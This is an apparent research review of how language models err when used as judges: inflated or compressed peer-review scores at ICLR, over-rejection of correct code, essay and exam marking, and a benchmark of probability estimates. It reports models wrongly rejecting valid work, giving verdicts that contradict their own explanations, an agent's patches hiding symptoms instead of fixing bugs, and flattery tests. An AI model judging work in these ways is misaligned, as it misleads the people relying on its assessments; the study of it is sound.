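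By ICLR 2026, AI-written reviews appear to have been common. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, analysed all the reviews. Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 were entirely AI-written and more than half showed some AI involvement. The average score rose with the amount of AI in the review. Fully human-written reviews averaged about 4.1 and fully AI-generated ones averaged higher, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

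These figures come from Pangram, which has a commercial interest in the problem. Its detector did not mistake any human-written review from ICLR 2022 for a fully AI-generated one. But Pangram didn't compare reviews of the same paper, so some of the difference in scores may reflect differences in the papers and reviewers. ICLR gave no estimate of its own in its response. It planned to use detectors only to flag suspicious cases, and to act when its area chairs found concrete evidence of a violation.

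ICML 2026 ran a randomised trial that provides the best available evidence on causation. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares a ban on AI with a permissive policy that let reviewers use models to understand papers and polish their reviews. Papers averaged 3.31 on a six-point scale under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy, and the conference accepted 27.0% and 26.5% of them respectively.

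The trial provides little evidence about how models judge papers, because neither policy allowed reviewers to delegate their judgment to a model. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5% under the permissive policy admitted to a forbidden use. Among reviewers assigned to a policy at random, Pangram's software classified 48% of reviews under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy as human-written, a difference of 13 percentage points. If AI involvement added a quarter of a point to a score, the two groups' averages would differ by about 0.03. The trial's comparison of reviews of the same paper from the two groups had a margin of error of about 0.07, so it could easily have missed such an effect.

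### Reviews written entirely by a model

Score compression is much stronger when no person is involved. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, GPT-4o reviewed 540 papers from ICLR 2025 and gave almost all of them a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality. It scored human-written papers 1.62 points higher than people did, and a separate sample of accepted papers 0.71 points higher. The researchers avoided the newer GPT-5 because its training data might have included the original reviews.

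Huang and Zhou tested whether such a model can't rank papers or only sets its scores at the wrong level. They gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 232 ICLR 2025 papers, chosen to cover the whole range of quality. It put 97% of its scores between 6 and 8. Human reviewers had scored about 60% of the papers below 6, but the model gave only 4.3% of those papers a score below 6. In the formula, q0 was 0.043 and q1 was almost 1, so the pass rate was about 97%, compared with a true rate of 40%.

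Yet the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with human scores, so they contained some information about quality. Huang and Zhou then scored all 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions that had human scores, and raised the model's pass mark until it rejected the same share of papers as people did. Agreement with the human decisions, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.004 to 0.112. A single human reviewer reached 0.341 against the average of the others. The model thus failed to reject anything largely because its scores were too high for the original pass mark, but its decisions were still poor after the pass mark was raised.

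Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found the same compression in two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The study used 165 papers from ICLR 2026, which took place after the models' training data ended. When the models read only the text, both gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to clear rejects, borderline papers and clear accepts. Human reviewers gave the three groups average scores of 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. The models therefore scored the clear accepts about right and the clear rejects far too high, as the lack-of-skill account predicts.

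Results for more recent models vary widely. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, collected 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions in the versions reviewers first saw. Human reviewers gave them an average of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL both gave 7.9. GPT-5's scores were inflated but informative, correlating with the human averages at 0.62. The other two models' scores were almost unrelated to the human ones.

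*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared LLM and human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, 100 each from those rejected, accepted as posters and accepted as talks (the higher honour). Gemini 3.1 Pro gave generous scores throughout, including an 8 for 16 of the 100 rejected papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came close to human scores for the rejected papers and the posters.

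| Model | Study | Rejected papers: AI / human | Accepted papers: AI / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Fichtl and colleagues (averages) | 8.0 / 3.7 | 8.0 / 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | Fichtl and colleagues (averages) | 7.9 / 3.7 | 8.0 / 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | Fichtl and colleagues (averages) | 6.4 / 3.7 | 7.3 / 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (medians) | 6 / 4 | 8 / 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (medians) | 4 / 4 | 6 / 6 |
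| Claude Opus 4.6 | Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (medians) | 4 / 4 | 6 / 6 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude still compressed their scores at the top. The human median rose from 5.3 for posters to 6.5 for talks, but no model distinguished between the two groups, and GPT-5.4 and Claude scored the talks lower than people did. Both models resemble the even-handed judge more than the lenient one. The contrast between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 may not be entirely due to the models, because the two studies also used different prompts. Fichtl and colleagues had each model write its review field by field, with every field building on the last.

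The mix of papers can also affect whether a model looks harsh. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers and found that most gave higher scores than people did. On ICLR 2025 papers, Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.81 points above the human average and GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 below it. But ICLR had accepted about three-quarters of the papers in that sample, and compressing scores toward the middle lowers the average for a strong batch. GPT-5.4's result is therefore only weak evidence that it is harsh, while Llama's is stronger evidence that it is lenient, because it scored even a strong batch well above the human average.

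### Missing faults and failing to weigh them

If the inflation occurs because models cannot tell weak work from strong, they should overlook serious faults. Alharbi tested this by planting 145 errors in 55 of the papers. An abstract, for example, might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times where the results reported 2.25. The two models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when told to cross-check claims against the results and figures. Giving them the papers' figures worsened detection and raised scores. When the models received no figures, half of their reviews described some anyway.

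Newer models are better at finding faults, but their scores don't always fall accordingly. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. They covered 46% of the human reviewers' concerns that the study classed as essential. After an adjustment for length, GPT-5 covered human reviewers' concerns about as well as another human reviewer did, but it still scored the papers 2.5 points higher than human reviewers did.

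The difficulty may be telling which faults are serious. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, reports that human reviewers find more critical flaws in papers that a conference later rejects, while AI reviewers criticise accepted and rejected papers in much the same way. If every paper gets a similar list of complaints, the length of the list does not indicate the score.

A pilot at AAAI-26, another large AI conference, produced similar complaints from users. The organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the AI reviews deliberately contained no scores or recommendations, so the pilot can't show whether the system would have been lenient. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones for spotting technical errors, but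 also thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. Among reviewers and chairs, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a person would probably have caught, and 46.6% agreed that it had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch.

### Why the scores sit high

Compression accounts for only a small part of GPT-5's inflation in the table. Its average scores for accepted and rejected papers were 0.87 points apart, while human reviewers' averages were 1.53 points apart. If its scores had been that compressed but centred on the human average of 4.3, it would have over-marked rejected papers by about 0.3 points and under-marked accepted ones by about 0.4. Instead, it over-marked rejected papers by 2.8 points and accepted ones by 2.1. If the model only lacked skill, strong papers would get about the right score or a little less, so lack of skill does not explain most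 of this excess.

A model may start from a high mark and lower it only when it finds a serious fault. Every missed fault would leave the score too high, and hardly any mistake would make it too low. This would explain the lopsided errors, and it fits Alharbi's results well. But human reviewers miss faults too. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Human scores stay low because reviewers know that most submissions are rejected, and a model that took this into account would start from a lower mark.

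Models may also interpret the scores differently from reviewers. ICLR labels an 8 "accept", for example, but reviewers treat it as the score for a very good paper. Explaining the scale with examples helps a little. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, GPT-5-mini gave 66% of papers an 8 when it had no examples. That fell to 50% when it had a reference paper for each score, chosen because all its human reviewers had given it that score. Even then, it rated 479 of 500 rejected papers at or above the study's acceptance threshold.

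Stricter instructions had a larger effect on the average. When told to be a tough evaluator, GPT-5-mini gave an 8 to only 7% of papers, and its average fell to about 5.8, close to the human average. But it gave 73% of papers a 6 and 20% a 5 or less, hardly more than the 18% with reference papers alone. The stricter instructions moved the cluster of scores down without making the model much better at identifying weak papers. The high average and the compression therefore seem to be partly separate faults. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest the same, since they were compressed at the top but not too high on average.

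Preference training could explain the high starting mark. Peer-review studies can't test this yet because they have used only trained assistants as reviewers, not base models. But if training made models favourable in general, they should also be generous as area chairs, and at least one model was not.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked it to write the metareviews. GPT-4o accepted 44 papers (19.1%), all of them among the 107 (46.5%) that the real area chairs had accepted. In the formula, q0 was therefore 1 and q1 was 0.41. GPT-4o had been lenient as a reviewer, but its only mistakes as a metareviewer were rejections of papers that the chairs had accepted. By contrast, area chairs who used AI themselves had about 24% higher odds of accepting a paper than other chairs did for the same reviewer scores, perhaps because they used AI more often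 when writing up acceptances.

Skill can explain some of GPT-4o's change, since the human reviews had already pointed out the papers' faults. Having those criticisms would stop it from accepting weak papers, but wouldn't make it reject more than half of the papers that the chairs had accepted. A misreading of the scale could explain both results, as the study suggests. If GPT-4o treats 7 as an ordinary score, it will give 7s to ordinary papers when it reviews them and reject papers that human reviewers scored 5 or 6. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same human reviews without the scores. If it then accepted about as many papers as the chairs did, the scale would be the likely cause.

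## The view that the direction depends on the task and the wording: code review and student grading

GPT-4o's change from lenient reviewer to harsh metareviewer fits the view that models have no general bias toward leniency or strictness, and that the task and its wording determine which way they err. The best evidence for this view comes from code review and student grading, where researchers have often found models too strict.

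### Models that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs met their written requirements. The models could not run the code. The more than 700 tasks came from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a correct solution and a buggy one, so the study could measure the rates of both false rejections (correct programs that a model rejected) and false acceptances (buggy programs that it accepted).

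The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for a short explanation, and the longest asked for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program. The table compares the shortest and longest prompts. Each cell gives false rejections first and false acceptances second, in per cent.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
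|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 73.2 / 0 | 35.9 / 3.7 | 87.9 / near 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 36.0 / 0.6 | 58.5 / 6.6 | 62.3 / 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 34.1 / 5.5 | 34.7 / 10.3 | 39.6 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 84.1 / 6.1 | 74.7 / 3.6 | 88.2 / 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 6.7 | 48.8 / 4.9 | 60.9 / 5.3 | 74.3 / 4.3 |

Even when asked the plain question, every model failed correct programs far more often than it passed buggy ones. By the formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4o's error rates on HumanEval mean it would report too few passes for any batch in which more than about 9% of the programs were correct.

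The longest prompt raised false rejections for every model. The average of GPT-4o's two error rates on HumanEval rose from 14% to 37%, so the prompt did not simply make it more careful. The prompt's wording may have encouraged rejections. Models had to provide an explanation and a fix only if their answer was no, and they had to give the verdict first, so writing the explanation could not affect it.

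Some of Mistral's results were exceptions. When asked the plain question, it passed 40% of the buggy programs in QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms with known defects, and failed 40% of the correct ones. Asking it for an explanation without a fix made it more lenient on HumanEval, raising its false acceptances from 6.7% to 14.6%.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of these rejections, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an example of an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Much of this harshness therefore seems to come from misunderstanding the code, so lack of skill can produce false rejections as well as false acceptances. Jin and Chen acknowledge that some rejections may be defensible, because a brief requirement can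 reasonably be read in a way that the official solution does not satisfy.

GPT-4o gave a verdict that contradicted its own explanation 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program that the explanation described as correct. Gemini contradicted itself 147 times, and in 88% of those cases it approved a program after describing faults in it.

### Models that approve bad code

A high rejection rate does not by itself show that a judge is harsh. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge patches that an AI agent had written for bugs in Google's code. Of the 504 patches that passed the test reproducing the bug, the judge rejected 219, or 43.5%. Some of these rejections were mistakes, including five whose reasons mentioned compilation errors even though the patches had passed the test. But about 27%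 of the rejections were for hiding the symptom without fixing the cause, a fault that such a test can miss.

Three engineers examined a sample of 115 patches that had passed the test and agreed on a verdict for each. They rejected 71, while the judge rejected 52. The judge wrongly passed 22 patches and wrongly rejected three, so it was lenient by this standard. The engineers had at first disagreed about 14 of those 22.

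The rubric affected the direction of these errors. A model drafted a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the real fix, and people then revised it, mostly by deleting unnecessary requirements. With the unrevised drafts, the judge made about 15 wrong rejections and 19 wrong approvals, judging from the reported accuracy figures, which is close to even. The drafts led the judge to reject valid patches that differed from the real fix. Revising them removed most of the wrong rejections but none of the wrong approvals, so the judge became both more accurate and more lenient.

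The 14 judges in *Beyond Consensus* assessed feedback on faulty code, not the code itself, and typically passed more than 75% of the invalid feedback. To reject a plausible comment about a program, a judge has to work out what the program does and what the student intended. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also passed the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers were also too generous, though they were judging patches written by copies of themselves.

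A model that agrees with a critical comment can also be too harsh on the code. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 AI agents, some instructed to disprove the claim, endorsed a report of a serious flaw in how the library handles encrypted messages, but a single test showed that the flaw did not exist. In another library, agents unanimously dismissed a flaw that turned out to be real and later received an official vulnerability number. These are only two incidents, but the first illustrates how a judge that accepts any claim it is given would look lenient when the claim is that a patch works and harsh when the claim is that the code has a flaw. This habit can't explain Jin and Chen's results, because their models answered no when asked whether correct code met its requirements.

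Missing context can also cause errors in both directions. According to *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), some judges passed faulty functions because they lacked context showing that the task needed certain objects from elsewhere in the program. Others failed correct functions for using code they were not shown, even when it was part of Java's standard library. Overall, every judge in that study underestimated the correctness of human-written code.

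An AI code reviewer can be strict about small problems but lenient about large ones, so it may flag many issues and still miss the worst bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI reviews helped expert developers find more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones.

### Student essays and exams

Comparisons of AI marks with teachers' marks also point in both directions. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, concludes that agreement depends heavily on context. The table covers the following recent studies:

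- Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, compared three models with the official marks at three British universities.
- Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, used three public essay collections, covering American schoolchildren and learners of English.
- Habibullah and colleagues used two computer-science exams at one university, each with two human graders per student.
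- Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, tested five models on university essays.
- *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) used AI-written answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam, which the human examining committee also marked.

| Study | Subject | Models | Rubric | AI marks compared with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
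| Corsi and colleagues | Psychology | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | Grade boundaries for GPT, none for the others | Stricter, by 0.8 to 4.2 marks out of 100 |
| Kucia and colleagues | English essays | Five open models | Names of the criteria, or the full rubric | Stricter, by 0.05 to 1.57 points on five- and six-point scales |
| Habibullah and colleagues | Computer vision | 17 open models | Full rubric and model solution | Mixed, with none more than 1.68 marks out of 35 too high |
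| Habibullah and colleagues | Machine learning | The same 17 | Full rubric and model solution | More lenient for 15 of the 17 |
| Gaggioli and colleagues | University essays | Claude 3.5, DeepSeek v2, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4, Mistral 24B | Several criteria | Mixed, but too high for coherence |
| *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* | Polish law | GPT-4o | Criteria for content and style | More lenient on every answer |

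AI reviewers and graders are strict more often in code review and student grading than in peer review. Alexander's seven graders and the autograder in *Mark My Works* were also stricter than teachers, while the grader built on Claude Code was slightly more lenient.

Some of these averages hide score compression. Corsi and colleagues found that the models' marks were on average 11.6 higher than human markers' for work the humans had marked below 50, and 11.9 lower for first-class work (70 and above). For work in the low 60s, the models nearly matched the human marks. When the teachers' marks for two assignments differed by ten, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. The mix of students therefore affects how lenient a model looks, as the mix of papers does in peer review.

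Noise in the human marks exaggerates this pattern, as it did with conference papers. If the marks from two human markers had a correlation of 0.7 and an average of 63, an assignment that one marker gave 75 would get only about 71 from the other. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between 0.47 and 0.93 for human markers of comparable work, so noise probably explains some, but not all, of the errors at the extremes.

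The direction also depends on the type of fault. The best model in the study by Kucia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B, marked English learners about one point too low out of five for grammar, but only 0.12 too low for cohesion. In another collection, it marked content 0.18 too high. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive grammatical slips when the meaning is clear. On the Polish exam, GPT-4o and the committee gave similar marks for style, but the model overlooked many legal weaknesses that the committee found. Models may therefore be strict about surface faults and lenient about faults that take expertise to see, as the lack-of-skill account predicts.

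### The level of the human marks

In many of these results, models tend to give ordinary work about 60% of the maximum mark, so they look strict where people mark higher and lenient where people mark lower. In the psychology study, each model averaged between 59.8 and 62.0, and humans averaged about 63.5. In *Mark My Works*, the AI averaged about 60 and the teachers about 80. At ICLR, people gave most papers less than 6 out of 10, and models looked generous.

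The two computer-science exams are a closer comparison because the same models marked both with the same kind of prompt. For a held-out group of students from each exam, human graders' marks averaged 72% in computer vision and about 48% in machine learning. Llama 3.1 8B's marks averaged about 57% and 62%, respectively. It was much too strict on the first exam and much too lenient on the second, although its average changed little.

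If the rule is right, the direction depends on the task mainly because human standards vary between tasks while the model's standard stays much the same. The rule has clear exceptions. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 41 points below the teaching assistants in Alexander's study, and some of the smaller models that Kucia and colleagues tested were more than a point too strict on a five-point scale. The two exams also differed in content and rubric, so the human average may not explain the difference.

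### What wording can change

The wording of the prompt can change whether a model marks too low or too high. On the computer-vision exam, Gemini Flash-Lite marked 1.8 points too low with a neutral prompt, 5.4 too low with a strict one and 4.0 too high with a lenient one. On the same exam, a strict prompt pushed 14 of the 17 open models outside the range that Habibullah and colleagues considered usable, and three of them gave almost every student zero.

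The strict prompt told models to award the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit for a task that did not run correctly. Some models stopped grading under this prompt, mainly because of these two instructions rather than the harsh tone. When the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept the instructions, one of those models still did not grade. A model that gives low marks because it was instructed to is not showing a bias of its own, so the finding that prompts can reverse the direction doesn't rule out a bias under neutral wording.

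The same strict prompt made seven of the 17 models more accurate on the machine-learning exam, where nearly all had been too generous, but it improved none on the computer-vision exam. The more lenient a model was under neutral wording, the more the strict prompt tended to reduce its error, with a correlation of −0.73 between the neutral bias and the change in error. Where the prompt helped, it only offset the model's leniency with an opposing bias toward harshness.

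Rubrics have less predictable effects. For Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric reduced the strictness of overall essay scores from 0.39 points to 0.05, but it increased the strictness of scores for separate criteria. In the psychology study, the full rubric made Gemini less accurate and hardly affected the other two models. Corsi and colleagues also told the models not to bunch their marks in the middle. The instruction improved none of the models and further lowered two models' marks, which were already too low.

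Small cues in the prompt can affect verdicts on code. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) added hints about authority, sentiment and length to judges' prompts, and found that accuracy rose when the hint favoured the right answer and fell sharply when it favoured the wrong one. If hints work equally well either way, this supports the view that wording determines the direction of the bias.

### Example verdicts and a one-sided response

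Many judging prompts include worked examples, each with a verdict, and one experiment suggests that these verdicts do not always work equally well. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) varied the example verdicts given to a Llama 3.1 8B judge, which compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers. They kept the judged answers the same and checked 200 from each of two datasets against a human consensus.

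People accepted 56.5% of the answers in the first dataset and 63.5% in the second. When the judge's examples included two acceptances and two rejections, its acceptance rates were within 2.5 points of these figures. With three acceptances and one rejection, it accepted 86% and 83%, or 29.5 and 19.5 points more than people did. In the first dataset, it wrongly approved 66 answers and wrongly rejected seven under this condition. With one acceptance and three rejections, it accepted 58% and 64%, close to the human rates.

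This asymmetry counts against the view that models have no bias of their own. If wording alone set the direction, equal pushes toward acceptance and rejection should have had roughly equal effects. Ahmad and colleagues propose that the judge was already biased toward acceptance, so examples of acceptance added to that bias, while examples of rejection first had to overcome it.

However, in three of the four tests with balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did. If it is biased, the bias must be in how easily its verdicts change. Suppose 30 of its rejections are close calls but only two of its approvals are. A small push toward acceptance would then add 30 approvals, while an equal push toward rejection would remove only two. A test with balanced examples would not reveal this difference. Ahmad and colleagues did not record how close the calls were, so their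 explanation is still a conjecture.

The experiment also used only one set of examples for each skew, and the set skewed toward acceptance had a different mix of question types. Other methods can make the same model harsher. With the strict prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 0.00 out of 35 on the computer-vision exam. The asymmetry is therefore evidence that one small judge responds unevenly to skewed examples, not evidence of a general resistance to harshness.

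### Whether the conditions can be named in advance

Llama 3.1 8B appears in four of these studies, so its results show how much the direction of the bias can vary within a single model.

| Task | Wording | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Checking HumanEval programs | Yes or no | Too strict: failed 57% of correct programs and passed 17% of buggy ones |
| Marking English learners' essays | Names of the criteria | Too strict by about 1 point out of 5 |
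| Computer-vision exam | Neutral | Too strict: 19.8 out of 35, against 25.3 from people |
| Machine-learning exam | Neutral | Too lenient: 40.5 out of about 65, against 30.9 from people |
| Judging answers about videos | Balanced examples | Within 2.5 points of people |
| Judging answers about videos | Mostly acceptances | Too lenient by 20 to 30 points |

These results are hard to reconcile with a constant shift toward favourable judgments, at least in this model. But the view that the direction depends on the task and the wording is compatible with any result unless someone can use it to predict which way a judge will err on a new task and prompt.

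The direction may depend partly on whether the judge has a reference answer, which might make it reject any answer that differs from the reference. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with the official answers to legal questions failed about 15% of the answers that people considered correct and passed only 3% of those they considered wrong. Removing the model solution from Flash-Lite's prompt on the computer-vision exam changed its bias from 1.8 marks too low to 3.3 too high. But when Shi and colleagues gave their judge the real fix instead of a rubric, it still made about 29 wrong approvals and seven wrong rejections.

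Whether a prompt asks for faults or fixes is a better guide, because such prompts usually make judges stricter. For the same reason, bug-finding prompts are a possible remedy for leniency. This wording predicts only the direction of the change, not whether the judge will end up too strict or too lenient. The level of the human marks may predict that, but using it requires some human marks for the task.

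Results from one setting are a poor guide to another. Across the 17 open models, accuracy on one computer-science exam had almost no relation to accuracy on the other, and Corsi and colleagues found no prompt that was best at all three universities. A sample of human marks is more reliable, but the sample size needed varies. Kucia and colleagues found that five essays were usually enough to detect the large bias in English learners' scores. For the American schoolchildren's essays, one combination of model and prompt had such a small bias that detecting it took 1,460 essays.

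## Does training set the direction? Probability estimates and forecasts

Most studies of grading and code review test finished assistants, so they can't separate the effects of training from those of the task. Cho and Koshiyama tested the effect of training more directly by using OptimismBench to put the same questions to base models and the assistants built from them. They concluded that training sets the direction of a model's bias. Their results show that training changes probability estimates, but their measure, Skew, measures optimism poorly.

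### Sixty scenarios, asked two ways

Each scenario describes an ordinary uncertain situation, such as a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the chance that the student passes the exam and, in a separate request, the chance that the student does not. Cho and Koshiyama wrote ten scenarios in each of six areas, including business, health habits and public policy, and designed them so that reasonable estimates would fall between 20% and 80%. They put each question to each model five to ten times and left out answers of exactly 50%, which some models gave far more often than others.

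Skew was positive for 14 of the 16 models, ranging from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It was negative only for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

Making the models' answers more random changed Skew by less than one point in the four models tested. In a related comparison of 17 models in six languages, the standard deviation was 7.2 points between models but only 1.5 points between languages. Skew therefore measures a stable trait of each model, but that trait may not be optimism.

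### What Skew measures

Skew is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would leave every score unchanged. A measure of optimism should change sign under that swap. Cho and Koshiyama write the formula as P(success) − (100 − P(failure)), which looks more directional but is equivalent.

The appendices use the same scoring. One describes a pair of answers as pessimistic even though GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. A model that answered 60 to both questions would count as optimistic, with a Skew of +20, even though it favours neither outcome.

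The study also reports the two averages separately for six models in a smaller pilot. The difference between the averages shows which outcome each model favoured.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | P(success) − P(failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
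| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Little directional optimism remains, since four of the six models rated failure as more likely than success, including three that count as optimistic by Skew. Gemini Pro and Haiku favoured failure slightly more than Sonnet did, yet only Sonnet counts as pessimistic. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest Skew in the table but favoured success by only 1.5 points, or 0.3 points using slightly different figures elsewhere in the study. Cho and Koshiyama recognise that this model inflates both estimates, but still classify it as optimistic.

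The last column doesn't show whether the models are too optimistic or too pessimistic, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes. All six models would be too optimistic if the exams, shops and exercise routines described succeeded 40% of the time, and too pessimistic if they succeeded 60% of the time.

A high Skew looks more like what survey researchers call acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect in human surveys is around 10%. But language models don't all tend to say "yes". Braun found that they leaned towards "no" in English, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". These results may not carry over to Skew, because a model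 may rarely answer "yes" but still give high percentages.

This tendency could still matter when a model judges work, because it resembles the habit of accepting any claim about a piece of code, favourable or not. OptimismBench doesn't test whether models with a high Skew behave this way as judges, but that would be easy to check.

### Tests of perspective and task

Cho and Koshiyama tried to rule out sycophancy by changing who the scenario was about. Replacing "a person" with "you" or "a close friend" changed the result by less than two points in the models they tested. They conclude that the bias does not come from sycophancy.

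Skew would be a poor measure of flattery, though. A flattering model might raise its estimate of a friend's chance of passing from 60% to 80% and lower its estimate of the chance of failing from 40% to 20%. The two estimates add up to 100% both before and after, so Skew would stay at zero. To detect flattery, the test would have to compare the estimates for good and bad outcomes separately.

The reversal in the seven-model pilot has a similar problem. Models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative, on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). One pair asked whether a council should approve a plan for bicycle lanes or postpone it for further study. Llama 3.3 70B had a Skew of −69.6, so its two ratings added up to about 30, or 15 each on average. This means it recommended against both options, not that it preferred the cautious one.

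When the same models rated the significance of the opportunities and risks in a scenario, the two ratings added up to between 116 and 142. This is consistent, because a venture can have both large opportunities and large risks. The pilot therefore gives no good evidence that changing the task made optimistic models pessimistic. It shows that the models tended to rate opportunities and risks as important but tended not to endorse a course of action, whichever side of the question it was on.

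### Base models and trained models

The comparison covers eleven pairs of base and trained models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and initial training on text. The last column gives the share of the base model's answers that were in a usable format.

| Model | Skew, base | Skew, trained | Change | Usable base answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
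| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | At least 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | At least 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | At least 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | 58–63% |
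| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | 58–63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | At least 99% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | 11% |

Training lowered Skew in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. Because Skew treats success and failure alike, these results show only that training made the Qwen models affirm either outcome less readily and the Llama models more readily. If Skew measured optimism, the results would be strong evidence against the simplest version of the preference-training account, which predicts a favourable shift in every family.

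Training didn't reliably make the estimates more consistent either. Skew moved closer to zero in five of the eleven models and further away in six. The base version of Qwen3 4B was almost perfectly consistent at +0.4, but the trained version scored −15.5.

Some base-model scores may not reflect judgments, because base models continue text and can write a plausible number without weighing the scenario. The two average answers from the base version of Llama 3.2 1B added up to about 66. A model that always wrote 33, whatever the question, would get almost the same Skew. If that is roughly what happened, much of the 41-point change came from teaching the model to answer the question.

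Unusable answers are another problem. Cho and Koshiyama attribute Llama's low rates of usable answers to formatting and report that these rates were unrelated to whether the question was about a good or bad outcome. The usable answers could still be unrepresentative in other ways, for example if the model failed more often on certain scenarios. Only about 130 of Mistral Small's 1,200 base answers were usable, and the study treats that comparison as a pilot.

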